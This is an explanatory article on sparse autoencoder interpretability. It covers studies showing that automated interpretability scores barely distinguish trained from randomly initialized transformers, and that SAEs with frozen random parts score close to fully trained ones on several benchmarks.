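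A random network has no predictive ability for the SAE to preserve. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, and a random network does no better even with its real activations. Suppose its three losses are 10.90, 10.85 and 10.80. The score is then (−0.05)/(−0.10) = 0.5. If $L_{\text{SAE}}$ were 10.75 instead, the score would be −0.5. The score is meaningless here because its numerator and denominator are both differences between equally useless predictions.

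Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a similar experiment by comparing the network's output probabilities after the replacement with its original probabilities instead of with the correct next token. SAEs from the trained network scored significantly better. But a random network's predictions are close to arbitrary, which leaves the SAE little to restore, so this comparison isn't fair either.

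### What the latents respond to

Heap and colleagues suspected that similar scores were hiding different kinds of latent, as they had in Anthropic's experiment. Reading through thousands of latents is slow, so they measured how many different tokens each one responds to. They took the excerpts used to write a latent's description and added up its activation on each token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the token-distribution entropy is

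$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

If a latent's total activation is 40, all of it on the word "trainers", then $p = 1$ for that word and the entropy is 0. If another latent has a total activation of 20 on "funeral", 10 on "grave" and 10 on "mourning", the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Using base-2 logarithms, its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A latent that responded equally to eight tokens would have an entropy of 3 bits. The values Heap and colleagues list for individual latents never exceed 0.74, even when the activity is spread over many tokens, so they appear to be on a compressed scale. They can be compared with one another but not with the entropies calculated here.

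In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout, as one would expect when a token's vector carries no information about which token it is. The 16 listed latents per condition from Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern:

| Condition | Mean entropy, layers 0–12 | Mean entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
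| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the trained network is hard to tell from the random ones. This makes sense, because the residual stream there is still close to the token embeddings. By the later layers the difference is large.

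Individual latents make the contrast more concrete. These examples also come from Pythia-6.9B:

| Condition | Layer | What the latent responds to | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | The word "black" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 16 | Numbers, often in street addresses | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of people's names, such as Jolie and Dunham | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 16 | The word "record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
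| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 28 | The symbol "&" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 12 | "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 24 | The word "vegetables" | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Step 0 | 8 | The dollar sign | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Step 0 | 16 | "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration" | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Noise control | 0 | Assorted words with no clear pattern | 0.56 | 0.50 |
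| Noise control | 12 | Articles, prepositions, common words and punctuation | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The "&" latent has a perfect score. It is in layer 28, near the end of the network, but it detects only which symbol is present, and a text search could do the same.

The latent for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" fails in a different way. SAEs are supposed to separate unrelated things that a single neuron mixes together, but this latent also mixes unrelated things. It still scores 0.92 because the explainer listed the words, and a scorer can use such a list to do the fuzzing task even if the latent doesn't represent a single idea.

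Some of the listed descriptions don't seem to fit at all. For one latent in a fully re-randomized network, every example shown contains the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir", but the description is "polite expressions of gratitude" and the AUROC is 0.95. The explainer may have seen other excerpts that fitted better, but a researcher couldn't detect the mismatch from the score.

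### High entropy and a high score

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the noise control also has high entropy. For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues examined each latent's entropy and auto-interpretability together, which is more informative.

In the noise control, every latent had high entropy and a low score. In the random networks, entropy and score were negatively correlated, so descriptions worked less well for latents that responded to more tokens. The trained network showed a weaker version of this trend, but it was the only condition with latents that were high on both measures. These latents responded to many different tokens that a single description could still cover.

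The listed examples support this. None of the 48 latents from random networks has an entropy above 0.4, and the two with the highest entropies, about 0.35 and 0.37, have AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.66. Nine of the trained network's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those nine have AUROCs above 0.8. One of the four is a latent for parts of people's names. A single token's embedding passing through the network unchanged can't explain a latent like that.

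This is the study's best evidence that the SAEs captured something training had put there, but Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and say that it doesn't measure abstractness directly. One reason is that a latent can depend on context and still respond to only one token. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Such a latent has an entropy near zero, the same as one that responds to every "the", so the measure probably understates how much the trained network differs from the random ones.

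Entropy could also overstate how abstract a latent is. A latent that responds to "Dog", "dog" and "dogs" has higher entropy than one that responds to "dog" alone, but is hardly more abstract. Also requiring a high auto-interpretability score wouldn't exclude such a latent.

### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about metrics

Heap and colleagues first released their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In an early version, they argued that a technique for understanding what a model has learned should distinguish trained models from random ones. They suggested that SAEs offer only limited insight into a model's learned computations, since SAEs did not always make this distinction.

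In January 2026, Heap and colleagues revised the paper for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They also changed the conclusion, which is now that a high average score is not enough to establish that SAEs learn meaningful features from trained models. They state explicitly that the result does not imply that SAEs fail to learn such features. They now recommend treating the common metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies" and using random networks as a routine baseline.

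The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The experiment found similar average scores, but the latents behind them differed. If the SAEs themselves had not distinguished the networks, the entropy results should have matched as well. Even the new title is slightly stronger than the abstract's claim that the scores are similar "in many settings".

But the revision doesn't solve the problem for earlier studies that relied on the average score alone. If a researcher reports that most of an SAE's latents are interpretable, with an AUROC of 0.85, the same would be true for a network with random weights.

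### Tests by other groups

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, one set on the finished model and another on the untrained step-0 version. Their auto-interpretability score was slightly higher for the trained model. They used detection scoring, and suggest that this may partly explain why their result differs from the fuzzing result of Heap and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random networks. The two groups also used different SAE sizes and different language models to write and score the descriptions.

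Both sets of SAEs scored far better than single coordinates of the residual stream. An SAE therefore makes activations easier to describe even when the network is random, so beating the raw coordinates doesn't show that the SAE has found features the network learned. The trained model's SAEs did clearly better than the random model's on sparse probing, which tests for concepts chosen in advance.

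Small differences between auto-interpretability scores from separate studies may not mean much. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and found that most of the variation in scores came from how the scoring was set up. Heap and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they used the same explainer, scorer and task for all five conditions. A different set-up might still change their absolute scores and the exact size of the gap.

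A more serious limit is that both groups used Pythia models, and there is less evidence from other model families. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs from a trained and a randomly initialized SmolLM2-135M and finds a difference at all ten layers tested. That difference is in the geometry of the SAEs, not in how well a language model can describe their latents.

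## Why would an untrained network yield interpretable features?

A network with random weights is useless for prediction, but it still applies one fixed function to all its input, so patterns in the text can survive into the activations, where an SAE can detect them. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations of how this happens. Some account for latents that are easy to describe, and others for activations that are easy to reconstruct.

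### A word always enters as the same vector

In any network, random or trained, the token "record" has the same embedding every time it occurs, and the residual stream carries that embedding through every layer. Attention layers add information from the surrounding text, which is different each time, but this is unlikely to obscure the embedding because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

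Two random directions in Pythia-6.9B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream are almost at right angles. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Suppose the activation for "record" is the word's embedding $e$, with length 1, plus a context vector $c$, with length 3 and an unrelated direction. The context then makes up nine-tenths of the squared length. A latent that uses $e$ as its encoder weights computes

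$$e \cdot x = e \cdot e + e \cdot c \approx 1 \pm 0.05$$

The same latent gets about 0 ± 0.05 for any other token, so a threshold of 0.5 separates "record" from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly. Real context vectors are less random than this, but the calculation shows that an SAE can find a word even if the network does very little. The Pythia-6.9B SAEs also have about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, enough for each token to have its own.

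Latents of this kind respond to spelling regardless of meaning. Heap and colleagues list a layer 20 latent, from a fully re-randomized network, that responds to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Mississippi, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Another, from layer 28 of a network that kept its trained embeddings, responds to "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness".

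Latents that respond to a single word are also easy to score. In the detection task that Karvonen and colleagues use, the comparison excerpts are chosen at random. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens, a random 32-token excerpt contains it about 0.3% of the time, so the scorer only has to look for the word. With broader latents, the scorer has to use judgement. One in layer 16 of the trained Pythia-6.9B is described as "nouns and prefixes related to death, mourning, and memorials", with a vague clause about suffixes. Its fuzzing AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the "record" latent in the same layer of a random network.

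Leaving out the written description wouldn't remove this advantage. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that the usual scores depend on how well the explainer was set up as well as how interpretable the latent is. They instead show a judge five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and ask which one doesn't. People were right 64% of the time on 105 latents from a trained model, compared with 20% for guessing. But the active tokens are highlighted, so for the "record" latent, four of the five excerpts would have the same word highlighted and the judge could easily pick out the fifth.

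Scores fell to chance in the noise control. This is consistent with the token explanation but also with others, because the control's random embeddings destroy all information about the text, including the context. The low token-distribution entropy of the random networks' latents is more specific evidence for the token explanation.

Trained networks have many such latents too. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many latents in a popular set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. They suspect an imbalance in the training data. According to the online write-up of *Tokenized SAEs*, text contains individual words and common word pairs far more often than any particular wider context, so an SAE reduces its error fastest by learning those first. Their remedy is to add a lookup table to the SAE, with one learned vector per token:

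$$\hat{x} = t_{\text{token}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The table handles the part of the activation that depends on the current token, so the latents only have to represent the rest. SAEs with the table generally reached the same prediction loss eight times faster across the layers of GPT-2 small. An ordinary SAE trained on a real network therefore seems to use much of its training to relearn the vocabulary. Adding the same table to SAEs for random networks would directly test how much of their auto-interpretability score comes from token identity.

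*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million latents from five trained models and reports that single-token latents, which respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, concentrate in layer 0. In residual-stream SAEs, they also become much less common as scale increases. Their concentration in layer 0 agrees with the Pythia entropy results, where the trained and random networks were alike in early layers and differed in later ones.

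### Latents that respond to position

Token identity can't explain every latent an SAE finds in a trained network, because some latents respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) includes positional latents in its taxonomy of dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and sometimes on more than half. Positional latents seem like something a random network could not produce.

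Whether an SAE can find position features in an untrained network depends on the architecture. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, mentions that SAEs trained at that point in GPT-2 small find a set of latents corresponding to these position vectors. A randomly initialized GPT-2 would also always add the same vector at the same position, so an SAE could learn "position 100" the same way it learns "record".

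A latent that covers a *range* of positions would be better evidence of training. In the trained GPT-2, the position vectors lie along a curve, and each latent covers a short segment of it. In a random network, the vectors for positions 100 and 101 would be unrelated, so we wouldn't expect one latent to cover both. Pythia adds no position vectors to its residual stream, so a random Pythia would have to derive position indirectly through its attention layers.

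### Multiplying by a matrix preserves superposition

Heap and colleagues also offer a more general explanation, which doesn't depend on single words. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of many directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds for activations:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a long vector of feature strengths, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

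$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This has the same form as before, except that the directions are now the columns of $WD$ and the noise has covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Since $z$ hasn't changed, the result is a sparse sum of the same features at the same strengths. The derivation holds whether $W$ is trained or random.

As an example, take three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no noise, and an arbitrary matrix:

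$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix sends the three directions to (0.5, 0.9), (−1.2, 0.4) and (−0.66, 0.86). If only the third feature is present, with strength 2, the input is (1.2, 1.6) and the output is (−1.32, 1.72), which is twice the third new direction. The angle between the third direction and the first changes from 53° to 67°, and the angle between the third and the second changes from 37° to 34°. But inputs with one active feature still lie on three lines, and an SAE can learn three lines as easily after the multiplication as before it.

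If $W$ has an inverse, as a random square matrix almost always does, the match can be exact. We can turn any SAE for $x$ into one for $Wx$ by replacing its encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}W^{-1}$ and multiplying its decoder directions, and any offset subtracted from or added to the activation, by $W$. For every input, the new SAE has the same latent values on $Wx$ as the old one had on $x$, so its auto-interpretability scores would be identical. Its explained variance might differ, because $W$ stretches some errors and shrinks others. Training also might not find this SAE, especially if $W$ shrinks some feature directions almost to zero.

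Token embeddings are an extreme case of the formula. Let $z$ have one entry for each of roughly 50,000 tokens, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and let the columns of $D$ be the 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Then $x = Dz$ exactly, with only one active feature, even if the embeddings are random. Single-word latents are thus the simplest case of preserved superposition. Trained embeddings may also have sparse structure, if words share components such as "plural" or "French", and random matrices would preserve that structure too.

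### What random nonlinear layers add

A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, which the derivation doesn't cover. Suppose a neuron with a ReLU receives 2 from one feature and −1 from another. It outputs 2 when only the first is present, 0 when only the second is, and 1 when both are, so the separate effects don't add up. But a ReLU network $f$ without offsets does satisfy

$$f(c\,d) = c\,f(d) \quad \text{for } c > 0$$

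Inputs that contain only one feature therefore still end up along a single direction, whatever the feature's strength. Problems arise when several features are present together, which is less common when features are sparse.

Heap and colleagues first looked at this in two dimensions. They drew 10,000 samples of three features from a Lomax distribution in which half the values are below 1 and one in a hundred is above 99. They projected the features into two dimensions with a random matrix, then passed the result through a random two-layer MLP with eight hidden neurons. In a plot of the MLP's inputs, the points form arms, because a sample with one very large feature lies close to that feature's direction. The outputs also form arms, with fewer points between them. This suggested that a random network might amplify superposition as well as preserve it.

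Their larger experiment used 512 features in 256 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction. About five were active in each sample, and some were active much more often than others. They passed 10,000 samples through a random MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons, then trained separate SAEs on its inputs and outputs. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

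With enough latents and a suitable L1 penalty, the SAEs recovered the known true directions of the inputs almost perfectly, as measured by the average similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction. The outputs have no known true directions, so the researchers measured how sparse an SAE could be while still explaining a given share of the variance. An SAE should achieve a better trade-off between sparsity and explained variance on data made of a few directions at a time than on noise.

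Before the MLP, SAEs trained on the superposed data were much sparser than SAEs trained on the noise at the same explained variance. After the MLP, they were only slightly sparser. Heap and colleagues conclude that a random MLP's outputs are fairly sparse almost regardless of its inputs.

They repeated the experiment with GloVe vectors, which are pretrained word embeddings. The GloVe vectors beat their matching noise by a smaller margin than the artificial data did, so by this measure they showed less superposition than data built to have it. Passing the inputs through a random MLP improved the trade-off for both the word vectors and the noise.

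The main plots measure sparsity as the L1 norm divided by the square root of the L2 norm. This measure depends on scale, which complicates any comparison between inputs and outputs. If an MLP only halved every value, the latent values could halve too, and the measure would fall by about 29% although nothing had become sparser. Comparing data with noise at the same stage is less vulnerable to this problem. Heap and colleagues also plotted their results using L0, which doesn't depend on scale.

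The main Pythia experiments are also in some tension with the toy result. If neural networks tend to make noise sparser, the noise control should have become easier to reconstruct with depth, as Heap and colleagues say they would expect. Instead, its reconstruction errors tended to grow. This isn't a clean test of the idea, because the control had trained weights, unlike the random MLPs, and a residual stream that carries the original noise past every layer. But it does show that the toy result doesn't transfer to every network.

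Extra sparsity could explain why an SAE reconstructs a random network's activations well, but not why its latents are interpretable. An SAE trained on a random MLP's response to Gaussian noise might reconstruct it well, but its latents would have no connection to any text, so a written description couldn't predict when they were active. A random network alone might make activations easier to reconstruct, but the latents can be interpretable only if the input contains something a person can recognize.

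Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve superposition and some evidence that they increase it, but did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers. Their toy networks have no attention layers or residual stream, so the results show that both effects are possible but not how large either is in Pythia.

### Features of the data and features of the model

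*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes an argument that also applies to trained networks. It distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations capture statistical patterns in the activations, and one could define them as the set that gives the shortest description of the activations in bits. Features of the model are the ones its own computations use, which would be the set that gives the simplest causal diagram of the network. An SAE sees only one layer's activations, not what later layers do with them, so the authors expect it to find features of the activations.

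Their simplest example is a network that computes some function $f(x, y)$ of two numbers. Suppose the points $(x, y)$ in all the available data lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. The activations will still trace a version of the curve. An SAE can approximate it with many latents, each active on a short segment, and a researcher may think those latents reflect something the network learned. A commenter on the post adds that comparing several layers doesn't necessarily help. If an MLP only rotates the curve, a method that predicts the MLP's output from its input can use the same segments.

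A random network is the limiting case of this example. It has not learned to use anything, so every pattern in its activations comes from the data or the architecture.

Even when the network uses the information, an SAE may divide it up differently than later layers do. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with two latents, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single latent such as "blue square". Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the single latent. But it favours separate latents when three items from each of two groups are present at once, because describing every pair takes nine latents and describing the items separately takes six. In both cases, the division depends on the statistics of the data, not on the network's later computations.

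One objection to the post was that researchers can test whether a network uses a latent by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The post's defenders agree that this provides some evidence, but point out that it can't distinguish the network's own direction from another direction close to it. Another objection was that knowing which concepts are present is valuable even if the SAE divides them up differently. The post's authors replied that this standard is too weak, because the raw neurons also contain all the information, divided up in an unhelpful way. They also accepted that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why the title includes "may be".

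The objection most relevant to random networks is that a good language model has to capture much of the structure in its data. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of SAEBench, has argued that this makes it unclear what observation would show whether an SAE captures structure the model uses or structure the model ignores. Another commenter made a similar point with the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which they take to imply that a successful model must contain a partial copy of what it models. As the commenter noted, the copy needs to include only what helps with the task, so it guarantees nothing about any particular latent.

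If the structure comes from the data, different data should give different results, and there is some evidence that they do. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess transformers, in which SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare. A word like "serendipitous" seldom appears, so a method that looks for sparse patterns will tend to find meaningful ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be as rare. They proposed this explanation after the result was known, and the two sets of experiments differ in more than their data.

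Heap and colleagues also raise the possibility that SAEs describe random networks accurately. A random transformer performs a simple computation: it passes along, and perhaps sharpens, the sparse structure of its input. A latent for the word "record" may accurately describe that computation, and the same latent could be accurate for a trained network too. A language model can hardly predict the next word without information about the current one, so finding single-word latents in a random network doesn't rule out that a trained network uses them.

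## Do autoencoders with frozen random parts score as well as fully trained ones?

An SAE with some parts frozen at random values can score close to a fully trained one on several measures, but no single partly random design does so on all of them. In these experiments, unlike those on random transformers, the network under study is fully trained.

Korznikov and colleagues released the main study in February 2026 and last revised it in November. Their headline claim is that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones in interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, but their detailed tables support a weaker claim.

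### A test with a known answer

Korznikov's team first tested whether SAEs recover features when the true ones are known. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features, and its sparsity matched that of the data. A feature counted as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, far below that threshold.

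In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, a few were common and most were rare, which is thought to be closer to real language models. The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, nested subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

| Architecture | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
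|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | About 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | About 0.1% | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, they explained about 71%.

A rough calculation shows how reconstruction can succeed without the features. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.34 with a vector of pure noise, so using it leaves 1 − 0.34², or about 88%, of the squared length. Repeating this on the remainder until 20 directions are in use leaves about 0.88²⁰, or 8%. The dictionary then explains over 90% of the vector's squared length, even though it was chosen independently of the vector. An SAE's encoder does less well than this because it chooses all its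 latents in one pass, but a large dictionary also lets it choose directions that happen to fit each input.

In the long-tailed version, almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. The training objective favors these because a rare feature contributes little to the average error. Recovering 9% of the features may therefore be less bad than it sounds. If a feature's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, the most common 9% of 3,200 features would account for about 72% of all occurrences. But an SAE that found only those would still miss the rare features a researcher might be looking for, such as one for deception.

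The TopK result is an exception to the general pattern. In the abstract of the first version, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that "SAEs" recover only 9% of true features, and they put the TopK figures in an appendix. In the revised abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they attribute the low figure to three out of four architectures. They suspect that TopK's simpler way of choosing latents is more stable on artificial data. They regard its near-perfect score as a product of the simplified setting because TopK SAEs with frozen parts also score about as well as trained ones on real activations. But if an SAE can score well without learning the right features, those similar scores don't show that the trained SAEs failed to learn them.

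The features in the artificial data are also hard to recover because their directions overlap. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. Suppose 20 features are active, each with strength 1, and we measure the activation along each of the 3,200 feature directions. The measurement for an active feature averages 1, but the other 19 active features add noise of about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44. The measurement for an absent feature averages 0, with noise of about 0.45. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 will measure above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. TopK still learned the directions, so the task was possible for an SAE and the other designs failed for some other reason. Features in real activations may interfere with each other more or less than this.

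A further simplification is that the features occur independently. The researchers acknowledged this as a limitation, but thought that more realistic data were unlikely to help SAEs that already failed on the easy version. The latest version includes a check on such data, from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed to imitate the correlations and hierarchies of real features. Some of its features can be active only when a broader parent feature is. The SAEs were allowed either 20 or 100 active latents, and the researchers measured recovery by the average similarity between true features and their closest learned directions:

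| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 active | Similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again did best by a wide margin. The other designs explained most of the variance, but their directions were, on average, far from the true ones. They were still clearly closer than random directions, which would score around 0.13 in the benchmark's 768 dimensions. So the gap between reconstruction and recovery also appears when features aren't independent, and its size depends heavily on the architecture.

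In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution against reading any of these percentages as a general recovery rate. They note that Chanin's audit reported average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 on the same hierarchical benchmark, using a stricter rule that pairs each learned direction with a different feature. The numbers depend on the artificial data, the architecture and the matching rule. Applying them to a language model would also require knowing how the model's features are distributed, and nobody knows this.

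### Three partly random designs

Real activations have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to comparison with SAEs that had less opportunity to learn. They built three frozen baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns as usual.
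- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change. The decoder learns as usual.

None of the three is fully random, because training still updates the offsets, the activation thresholds, and whichever large matrix is not frozen. For Gemma-2-2B, that matrix alone has 73,728 × 2,304 entries, or about 170 million.

The random values came from one of two distributions. In the first, every direction was equally likely. In the second, the directions followed the covariance of real activations, so they pointed more often where activations vary most. This option uses some information from the trained network before the SAE's training begins. The covariance-based option worked better for the Frozen Decoder, and the uniform option generally worked better for the other two, so the main results use those combinations.

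They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Each SAE saw 500 million tokens of text, which took about 12 hours on one high-end processor. The BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active at a time, are:

| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
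|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The auto-interpretability test used 200 latents sampled from each SAE, excluding those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did. Mean accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder, although the abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

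### Do the baselines match?

The abstract compares the frozen baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 vs 0.90), probing (0.69 vs 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs 0.72). The baseline scores come from more than one SAE. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. Taking the best of three baselines on each measure makes the overall match look closer than any one of them achieves.

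The latest version also reports significance tests, which compare the differences between designs with the variation between training runs. Each score has 30 comparisons, one for each combination of two architectures, three layers, and five frozen variants (two random distributions for the Frozen Decoder, two for the Frozen Encoder, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder). Fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21, and on causal editing in 20.

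These counts somewhat overstate the trained SAEs' advantage, because they include the less successful choice of random distribution, which in a few cases produced an SAE that barely worked. A JumpReLU Frozen Decoder on Llama, for example, explained none of the variance and scored no better than chance on probing. But when scores vary so much between runs, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the two kinds of SAE perform equally well. For BatchTopK on Llama, the fully trained SAE scored 0.766 on probing and one Frozen Decoder scored 0.709, but the difference was not significant because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.039.

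The probing score is noisy even for a fixed SAE. Chanin ran the benchmark five times on one SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. He concluded that when two SAEs are scored once each, a difference below about 0.035 is unreliable. The difference between 0.69 and 0.72 is below that threshold. This could support the claim of a match, but the test is also too noisy to detect a modest advantage.

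Probing with five latents is more precise, with a threshold of 0.012. The trained SAE leads the best baseline by 0.052 in this test, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder trails by 0.126. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are larger with five latents, and suggest that partly random SAEs are worse at combining complementary latents. Their abstract reports only the one-latent result. Their comparison used the original probing suite. Chanin's one-latent threshold for the newer, larger suite is just 0.004, so repeating the comparison there would be an easy way to settle whether the small gap is real.

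The results for other layers are also mixed. With JumpReLU at layer 12, a Frozen Decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on one-latent probing, scoring 0.702 against 0.704. At layer 19, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 and the best baseline scored 0.736.

### What freezing a decoder leaves free

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing scores both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Neither calculation uses the decoder direction. In two of the three baselines, the encoder trains freely on real activations, so it can learn to respond to time expressions or French text even if the matching decoder direction is random. Good scores for these two designs therefore show that interpretable latents don't require learned decoder directions, but not that they arise without learning.

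The encoder determines the auto-interpretability score, so the Frozen Encoder is the proper test of whether the SAE's training affects that score. Each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training can adjust only the threshold the response must exceed to count. Most of these latents were hard to describe, so the SAE's training did make a large difference to auto-interpretability.

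Still, a minority of latents with random encoder weights scored well. The researchers' examples for their baselines include "words expressing kindness", "time-related expressions indicating future events" and "names of sports teams", and at least one comes from a Frozen Encoder. They chose these examples from the best-scoring latents, so they are not typical. But the examples are more abstract than the mostly single-word latents from random transformers, as one would expect when the activations come from a trained network.

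The probing result for the Frozen Encoder is more damaging to SAEs. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The trained SAE scores 0.721, or 0.221 above chance, and the Frozen Encoder scores 0.638, which is 62% of that gain. Most of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy is therefore not evidence of learned features, because random projections can achieve it too.

Korznikov's team attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one. Suppose, for example, that positive and negative examples of a concept differ by eight standard deviations along one direction. Of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to that direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so the two are almost at right angles. Along this random direction, the two groups still differ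 by 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 standard deviations, and the best cut-off sorts about 64% of examples correctly. Real activations are less regular, but the example shows that scores of this size don't require a latent that represents the concept.

### Editing scores near the floor

Causal editing does use the decoder directions, so it is a better test of a frozen decoder. At layer 12, the strict Frozen Decoder scored 0.554 and the trained SAE 0.720. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the random directions kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. The Frozen Encoder kept 64% of it. Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE, and with 320 active latents it scored slightly higher, at 0.78.

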